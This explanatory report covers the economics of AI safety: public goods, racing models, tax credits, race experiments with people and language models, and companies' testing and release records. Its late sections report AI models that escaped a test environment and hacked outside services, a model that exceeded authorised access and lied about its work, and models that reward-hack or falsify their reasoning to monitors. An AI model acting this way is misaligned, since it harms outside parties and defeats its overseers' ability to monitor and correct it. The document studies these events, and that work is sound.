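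The most profitable safety research probably also improves the product. Blomquist and colleagues write that safety work on reliability, and on supervising models at tasks people find hard to check, also makes AI more capable. They think testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities. If companies follow profit, they are likely to neglect any of this separable work that their customers don't ask for, such as preparing for systems more dangerous than any now on sale. They also have a reason to describe capability research as safety research, a practice critics call safety-washing.

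Publication records are only a weak test of this prediction. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model used the titles to classify them as safety, capabilities or other work. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but had fallen markedly at Anthropic.

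Readers pointed out that the analysis missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. They also objected that companies rarely publish work that makes their leading models more capable, which can make safety look like a larger share of their research than it is. DeepMind's share can look too small, because it publishes many scientific papers that have little to do with its main models. The analysis also put all safety work in one category, so it can't show which topics companies neglect. The July 2026 safety grades, in which six of nine companies failed on existential safety, fit the prediction better, though they assess companies' general preparations as well as their research.

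### Freedom from catastrophe

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how people's contributions combine. For some, such as clean air, the total matters. For weakest-link goods, the smallest contribution matters most. People on a low-lying island, for example, are only as safe as the lowest stretch of their sea wall. For best-shot goods, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can use the best one they find.

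These differences change who has a reason to contribute. With a weakest-link good, a developer can't free-ride, because becoming the least careful reduces its own protection. But it gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model. With a best-shot good, one contributor is enough, so each developer may wait for another to contribute.

Blomquist and colleagues find examples of each kind of public good in AI. Common safety standards need broad participation, partly because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. Monitoring dangerous development is a weakest-link problem, like watching for new diseases, because an outbreak anywhere can cross borders. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended, is closer to a best-shot good, because a breakthrough in one laboratory could help all of them.

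Even when every developer adds some danger, the total risk can depend mostly on one of them. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. The total risk is about 2.4 percent. It would fall only to 2 percent if the four careful developers eliminated their risks, but to 0.5 percent if the careless one cut its risk to 0.1 percent.

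The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades suggest that developers differ this much in how careful they are. Anthropic ranked highest, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing overall grades. The rankings also change quickly. In that edition, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. But a bad grade isn't an estimate of risk, because a company with poor safeguards and a mediocre model may be less dangerous than a careful company with the world's most powerful model.

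Safety knowledge can help with the weakest-link problem if using it puts a developer at little disadvantage. One laboratory may be enough to discover a method, but the method prevents a catastrophe only if the least careful developer adopts it. If it makes a model 30 percent slower, a developer in a close race will probably leave it out. Reducing the slowdown to 1 percent might do little for careful developers, who would have used the method anyway, but it could make everyone much safer by persuading the least careful one to use it. This is a reason to fund research that lowers the alignment tax, even when a working method already exists.

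*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models which developer a government should subsidise. It suggests that when the least careful developer sees almost no risk, subsidising its more safety-conscious rival is typically better. A company that sees no danger would presumably spend much of the money on going faster. When the companies' beliefs about risk differ less, the answer is unclear, and subsidising the somewhat less careful one is sometimes better.

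Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as everyone's concern can also weaken the responsibility of the few companies and countries that build the most powerful systems. They add that poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their development, as many feared climate agreements would. They favour building on national and regional rules first, which is how nuclear and aviation safety developed before international standards emerged.

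### Shared danger and the contest for leadership

A government could try to make developers take into account more of the danger they create, or reduce the advantage of being first. Gan's model of three competing laboratories helps show how much each approach might achieve. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

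Each laboratory puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and decides how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up and makes every later stage less dangerous. Slower development therefore gives researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems.

A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories would destroy the future profits of all of them. When they move at the same speed, each causes a third of the danger. But each considers only its own profits, so it ignores two thirds of the harm its speed does to the group. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Competition for commercial leadership gives the laboratories a second reason to hurry.

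#### How long would a laboratory wait?

Under a common rule, the laboratories slow down together, so none falls behind the others. Each month of delay costs them only 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. They accept another month of delay whenever it reduces the cumulative danger by at least that much.

A month's delay also reduces a racing laboratory's chance of winning the prize, which brings its loss from waiting to 2.75 percent. Because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger, it will wait only if the month reduces the total danger by three times that loss, or about 8.3 percent. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the forces.

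| Forces at work | Reduction in danger needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible improvement. Removing it after the hazard externality has been removed lowers the chance from 33 to 5.8 percent, which is 39 percent of the possible improvement. These two shares average to the 65 percent mentioned earlier.

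#### A less dangerous race

Gan also recalculates the results for a race with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if it is done first and 20 percent if it is done second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains more than half of the improvement on average.

The contest matters less here because of how Gan sets its strength. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. When the danger is lower, laboratories give up less safety by hurrying, so a weaker contest is enough to make them hurry as much. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 15 percent and the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for only 35 percent of the improvement. If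 the chance is below about 11.8 percent, the laboratories would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a contest.

Surveys of AI researchers typically find median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan notes that the risk should be higher in a full-speed takeoff than in general. Someone who puts the risk near 5 percent can't use the 65 percent figure to argue that competition is the main problem.

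The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also leaves customers out of the laboratories' payoffs, so a laboratory doesn't lose sales when its AI systems misbehave. The model therefore can't show whether market rewards for safety would slow the race, and it doesn't count what customers lose by waiting almost six years for better systems. The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint profits, so it leaves out the much larger losses that a catastrophe would cause to everyone else.

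#### What publishing and restraint can do

In the model, laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added, so free-riding would discourage capability research as it does safety research. Publication would work less well in practice, because companies would delay it or keep some findings private, and foreign competitors could use what they published.

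Restraint by one laboratory helps much less than the common rule. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two slow from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the improvement the common rule would bring.

The laboratories also respond to better safety research by taking more risk. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge and the laboratories kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

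### How much should society spend?

A common way to value safety starts with what people will pay to avoid death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 percent. U.S. agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual U.S. GDP per person.

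Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction in about a decade, and that spending could remove at most half of this risk. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well spending works, and the best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1 percent of GDP, and in 33 percent it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. None of these results counts the lives of future generations.

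The calculation appears to understate the cost. It counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year's lost consumption. Under Jones's own assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, would return only about 40 cents each. So in the main case, people who cared only about their own lives would do best to spend nothing.

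If the cost is counted in all ten years and the other assumptions stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the best amount is again about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though these weren't estimates for a single decade. The case for spending on this scale therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed, on more effective spending, or on giving some weight to future generations.

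A smaller budget for research that works well is much easier to justify. Suppose $10 billion of research would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That would save an expected 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion. For a developer worth $1 trillion, the same reduction would protect an expected $100 million of its value, so it wouldn't pay for the research. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

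Actual spending is hard to measure. The donors listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. One organisation, Coefficient Giving, was to provide more than half of the 2026 money. The 2026 total is only about 0.006 percent of American GDP. One percent would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones for Stanford's business school.

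The donor figures leave out companies' own spending. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) write in *Racing to Safety* that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. Olson (2026) estimates in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. At a ratio of 50 to 1, companies would have to spend $15.5 trillion on capabilities, about half of American GDP, for their safety spending to reach 1 percent of GDP.

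A lopsided ratio doesn't prove that companies spend too little, because nobody knows the right ratio and reliability work could count on either side. The $10 billion research budget example is better evidence, if such research exists, because it compares one more project's value to society with its value to the company.

### Would a tax credit help?

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax system to make safety research more profitable. American politicians see AI as a race with China and resist rules that would slow only American companies. A tax credit could reward safety without making capability research unprofitable. They would also give consumers incentives to buy secure AI products, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

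In the earlier example of five developers that share their safety research, a 20 percent credit would raise the total from 4 units to about 6. Reaching the collectively best level of 100 would take an 80 percent credit, because each developer gets only a fifth of the benefit of the research it pays for. Taxpayers would then be paying for most of the research.

Some of the money would go to work that companies would have done anyway. To limit this, the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers only companies that spend more on AI security research than they did the year before. But a company that raised its spending from $100 million to $150 million and then kept it there would qualify only in the year of the increase. Companies would also have to keep a public policy on managing risk as their models improve, and publish their findings, apart from sensitive details, which would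 give rivals and the public access to research that taxpayers helped fund.

Tax officials would also need to decide what counts as safety research. Training a coding agent not to delete a customer's files makes it both safer and easier to sell. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, would rely on the tax authority's experience with other research credits, detailed company records, and industry benchmarks. These should expose crude attempts to relabel ordinary work as safety research, but a company will usually know better than an inspector whether it would have done the work for commercial reasons. The earlier version would also give buyers a tax credit for AI products certified as reliable, like existing tax breaks for energy-efficient goods.

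A credit for safety research would leave laboratories competing for leadership. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent leads the laboratories to increase the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but with the same safety share and a common rule, it falls to 4.1 percent. Gan doesn't expect the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race either, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

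Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, and using the revenue for safety research. Unlike a credit, the tax would make capability research more expensive. But safety researchers need the same chips, so it would raise their costs too unless lawmakers exempted them. Neither a tax nor a credit in the United States would directly change what DeepSeek or Mistral spends on safety, though both companies could use any methods that American developers published.

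## What do experiments and company records show about safety under pressure?

Models of racing assume that a developer takes more risk when a rival does, or when it is about to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people for both reactions. They paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race, choosing between safe and fast development in each round. Real companies' decisions are harder to study, because outsiders can see when a model comes out but seldom how much testing came before it.

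### A race between two people

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

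Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 percent chance of a setback. Losers always kept their earnings from the rounds.

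The following table applies these rules to a nine-round race and gives one player's expected earnings.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, two players do far better if both stay safe. But a player can beat a rival who always stays safe by playing just one Unsafe round, which adds little risk. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent reduces the reward for that one Unsafe round only from 103 to 99.

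Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 people. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The second was that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often that person chose Unsafe. But both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and taste for risk had no clear effect. The small difference between 103 and 99 may help explain why the higher maximum didn't reduce unsafe choices.

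The researchers then added the group with a 10 percent maximum, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This rate was significantly higher than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions. The groups differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

#### How players reacted to each other

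The results about rivalry are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest result is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

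In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, the factor was only about 1.3 and just missed statistical significance. That regression adjusts for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. It may therefore understate imitation, since a pair can become reckless because its members copy each other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although it gives the paper its title. After both players chose Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in the next round. This result is barely significant in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more careful when they were ahead. Unsafe choices also move players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

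A setback in this game hurt only the player who had it, yet players still took the risk more than half the time. That fits the earlier worked example, in which a developer pays for all the harm it causes but spends too little on safety because it is in a race. However, every player had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the risk-taking the rivalry caused. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in each round. A comparison group in which each person played alone for a fixed prize would have settled that.

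The 56 percent figure can't be applied to companies, which have far more than £2 at stake and have lawyers, boards and safety staff who can object. The players' habit of answering a rival's Unsafe choice with one of their own is more likely to apply, because Askell and colleagues give commercial reasons for it. But the players saw each other's choices after every round, while a company rarely knows how long its rival has tested a model. It may respond to rumours of a launch, or assume that its rival has cut testing short.

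### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the race, each playing against itself. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
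| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the state of the game, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

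Instructions strongly affected the models' choices. Five of the seven models also played the game with a description of the executive they were acting for. Their share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the executive was described as willing to take risks than when the executive was described as cautious. A company that let an AI agent decide how long to test a product could therefore get very different answers depending on how it worded the request.

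Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results don't settle whether more competitors increase the danger, a question on which economic models give conflicting answers.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues didn't test this in the seven models in the table, but they did test a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but could work out the state of the race after another move only 22 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. So a model that chose Unsafe might have been trying to win the race, or it might have lost track of the score.

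### Testing time, staff and computing power

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days instead of months to check its most powerful models, according to people who had tested the company's models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors.

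OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true. If a program can do in a day what used to take people a month, a shorter test may be just as thorough. But some faults still take time to find, because testers have to think of new ways to attack a model. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing what the testers did with their time and what they missed.

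OpenAI reportedly gave one safety team far less computing power than it had promised, but the reason is less clear. In July 2023 the company promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything near 20 percent, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

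Leike wrote on leaving that safety had come second to new products. This insider's account is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a missed target alone. Competition is a plausible reason for those priorities, since product teams wanted the same chips. However, OpenAI had also been through a bitter internal conflict in November 2023, when its board, including Sutskever, tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The team might have broken up after that even if OpenAI had had no competitors.

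Other safety staff left in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had co-written the 2019 paper on cooperation. Headcount is an uncertain measure of safety work, though, because companies rename teams and move people between them, and some who left OpenAI, such as Leike, went on to do similar work elsewhere.

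#### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies connect rivalry with safety more directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported.

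In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its means of controlling them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The reason given in its new safety policy is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

This is the closest any company in the record comes to naming competition as its reason for giving up a safety measure. However, Anthropic gave up a promise, and nobody outside the company knows whether the old rule would have stopped any training run in 2026. The change may therefore not have reduced Anthropic's safety investment at all. Competition is also a convenient explanation for a company that wants to keep going for other reasons, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting it wants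 the revenue.

### Releases that companies delayed

In the summer of 2026, several companies released models later, or in a more restricted form, than they could have, though not always by their own choice. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Because the government requested that delay, it is weak evidence of what the market rewards. The same month, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, and a manager at Anthropic described the company as "deliberately more conservative" about it.

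OpenAI made larger sacrifices after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to sell. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave safely.

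OpenAI also slowed work on its Astra model because, as it said on 7 August, it couldn't rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI told the White House about the delay, and Axios thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking.

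OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring system, which watches models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This isn't comparable with the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023, which was a share of all its computing power at the time, but the company has at least reported the monitoring figure as a running cost. It said it wouldn't charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic, meanwhile, said that it didn't need to slow down.

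OpenAI later said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The size of that disadvantage is hard to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout the pause. GPT-6 Astra was on sale within five weeks of the August announcement, but outsiders can't tell how late it was because OpenAI hadn't published a release date beforehand.

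OpenAI's motives are no easier to determine. After a break-in at another company, it had to consider lawsuits and new regulation as well as the danger itself. By September it was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. In the same week, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff. A company short of computing power gives up less by training more slowly, because it can use the spare chips to serve customers.

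The strongest case of a company holding back a model came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report accurately on what it had done (Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). So the company gave up a product it could probably have sold, while it was releasing new models every few weeks.

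Yet customers would have noticed and disliked some of the faults. A business doesn't want an agent that opens applications without permission and then lies about it. The cancellation therefore fits the view that the market rewards safety at least as well as it fits the view that OpenAI sacrificed profit for the public. A model that served its users perfectly and endangered only other people would have been a better test of the second view. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost an upgrade rather than its main product.

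### What employees told Axios

Staff know more than outsiders about what safety work their companies skip. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Axios in November that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

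Part of the problem is that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training. Some of the most advanced models also hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it for the people and programs that check them. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff who understood the consequences of release feared that executives would put profit before safety.

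An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, to allow time for more security work.

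The employees' fear is good evidence that people inside both companies feel commercial pressure. But it is a prediction about what executives will do, and Mills doesn't report that either company released a particular model against its safety team's advice. The sources are also anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than others to call a journalist. But both companies' leaders have said similar things in public. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. OpenAI was by then calling for someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

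Some employees would prefer to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. A company that did this would give up sales, but it could still use the models to speed up its own research, so it wouldn't have to fall behind. Unreleased models can also harm outsiders, as the ones that hacked Hugging Face did. Withholding a model is therefore a poor measure of safety investment unless we also know how the company uses the model itself.

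### How could anyone measure the effect?

There is plenty of evidence that AI companies feel pressure from rivals, and some evidence that they have shortened tests, broken a promise about computing power and weakened commitments. But there is no comparison showing what the same companies would have done with less competition. The public record can't provide one because it is a biased sample. Companies announce delays that make them look responsible, while skipped tests become public only if an employee talks or something goes wrong.

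A useful dataset would cover every major model, including those that companies never released. For each model, it would record the planned and actual testing time, the staff and computing power used for safety work, the planned and actual release dates, and when the company learned of a rival's plans. Researchers could then study cases where a rival unexpectedly moved a launch forward.

Suppose a company competing with a close rival for the same customers cuts its testing from ten weeks to six. Over the same period, a developer with no close rival goes from ten weeks to eight because automated tools have made testing faster. Automation probably explains two of the four weeks the first company cut, and the other two may be due to the rival. With only one case, the difference could easily be chance. Since each company releases only a few major models a year, researchers would need records from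 several companies over several years.

They would also need to know whether shorter testing missed more faults. One way is to count the serious faults found after release and assess whether a longer test would have caught them. Another is to have an independent team test a sample of models on the old, longer schedule and see what it finds that the company's own testers missed.

OpenAI probably has some of the most informative records. Its safety group makes recommendations that leadership can reject, so the company could list each recommendation, the decision and the date. If leaders rejected recommendations more often in the weeks after a rival's launch than at other times, that would be much stronger evidence that competition erodes safety than anything now public. An outside auditor could count the rejections without publishing details of unreleased models.

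## Do the criticisms of the 2019 paper hold, and have companies cooperated?

Askell and colleagues thought companies could avoid a race if each had good reason to expect the others to be careful. Some objections imply that the paper exaggerates the problem, because a company that caused a catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else. Other objections imply that it relies too much on voluntary cooperation.

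### Would fear of a catastrophe be enough?

A developer that loses control of a powerful AI system endangers itself directly, whereas a country that fires a nuclear missile is harmed only if its enemy fires back. The developer therefore has a selfish reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, and if it hurries anyway, it probably thinks the danger is small. On this view, disagreement about risk, rather than competition, is the main obstacle to safety.

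Askell and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote. Companies won't ignore a widespread harm if it also hurts them or their customers, but they may still give it too little weight.

An invented example shows how beliefs about risk and competition interact. Two companies can each build a powerful system or hold back. A company's payoff is 100 if it wins safely, −900 if there is a disaster, and 0 if it loses to a safe rival. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The table gives one company's expected payoff, based on how likely it thinks the winner's system is to cause a disaster.

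| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Only this company builds | Only its rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 80 | −18 | 31 |
| 7% | 0 | 30 | −63 | −16.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −180 | −140 |

A company that puts the chance at 2 percent would rather both companies build than both hold back, so it would refuse even an enforceable agreement to hold back. At 7 percent it would welcome an enforceable agreement but break an unenforceable one, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 20 percent the game is a Stag Hunt, and the company would hold back if it thought there was more than a 29 percent chance that its rival would too. The boundaries between these cases are at about 5 and 10 percent.

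The objection is partly right, because disagreement about risk can start a race, but competition then draws in the company that understands the danger. If both companies put the risk at 20 percent, they mainly need to reassure each other. If one puts it at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent, the optimist will build whatever happens. The worried company knows this and expects to lose 140 by building too and 180 by standing aside, so it builds, even though it would prefer that neither company did.

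People who oppose slowing down often call the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which no agreement can last without enforcement. In the example, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only for a narrow range of beliefs about the danger. Askell and colleagues don't claim that the race is one. They define a collective action problem broadly enough to include a Stag Hunt in which the companies distrust each other, and they warn that a situation can look like such a problem when everyone would in fact gain by cooperating.

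The boundaries also depend on how much a company wants to win. An executive who hopes that AI will cure ageing in time to benefit them might want to win as much as they fear disaster. The Stag Hunt would then begin at a 50 percent chance of disaster instead of 10 percent.

Grace questions whether coordination is as difficult as people assume. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have all warned of a huge danger to humanity while taking part in the AI race. If the four talked and agreed that they wanted to pause, she asks, couldn't they persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check that everyone complied?

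By September 2026 all four had at least said they wanted something similar. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up, and the other three soon expressed support. That is some evidence for the 2019 paper, because companies facing a collective action problem should want a limit that binds all of them even if none will adopt it alone. A company that thought the danger was small would have less reason to ask for one. But a company gives up little by asking for a limit that nobody has written yet. Critics such as the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

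### How much is a short lead worth?

Leads in AI have often been short. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities that anyone could download. If rivals catch up within months, coming first may not seem worth a dangerous shortcut.

The 2019 paper allows for this by analysing only cases with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. But quick imitation reduces the pressure to hurry less than one might expect. Suppose the company with the best model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, and the rival will be ready on a fixed date. Another month of testing then costs the company $1 billion, whether its lead would have lasted three months or three years. With a three-month lead, that is a third of its total extra earnings.

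Quick imitation does remove some longer-lasting rewards of leading, because customers have less time to build their software around the leader's model and the leader collects less data before competitors arrive. A developer will give these losses less weight if it expects a small lead to grow. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to speed up its own research, and a company that believes this has reason to value a lead of even a few weeks.

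*Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about countries, goes further and argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest. It argues that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people expect from racing at much less risk. That may well be true if everyone cooperates, but a company deciding on its own also has to consider what happens if its rivals don't. In the table, a company that is sure its rival will build does better by building too.

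### Can talk of a race cause one?

In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Developers who believe there is a race may cut corners, and governments that believe it may find it harder to cooperate. Askell and colleagues share this worry, although their paper is largely about racing.

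The example above shows when the worry is justified. Suppose a company puts the risk of disaster at 20 percent and the chance that its rival will hold back at 40 percent. It expects to lose 108 by holding back and 124 by building, so it holds back. If a year of speeches about winning the race lowers its estimate that the rival will hold back to 20 percent, the expected losses become 144 and 132, and it builds. The rival can reason the same way, so the speeches could start a race between two companies that would both have preferred to wait.

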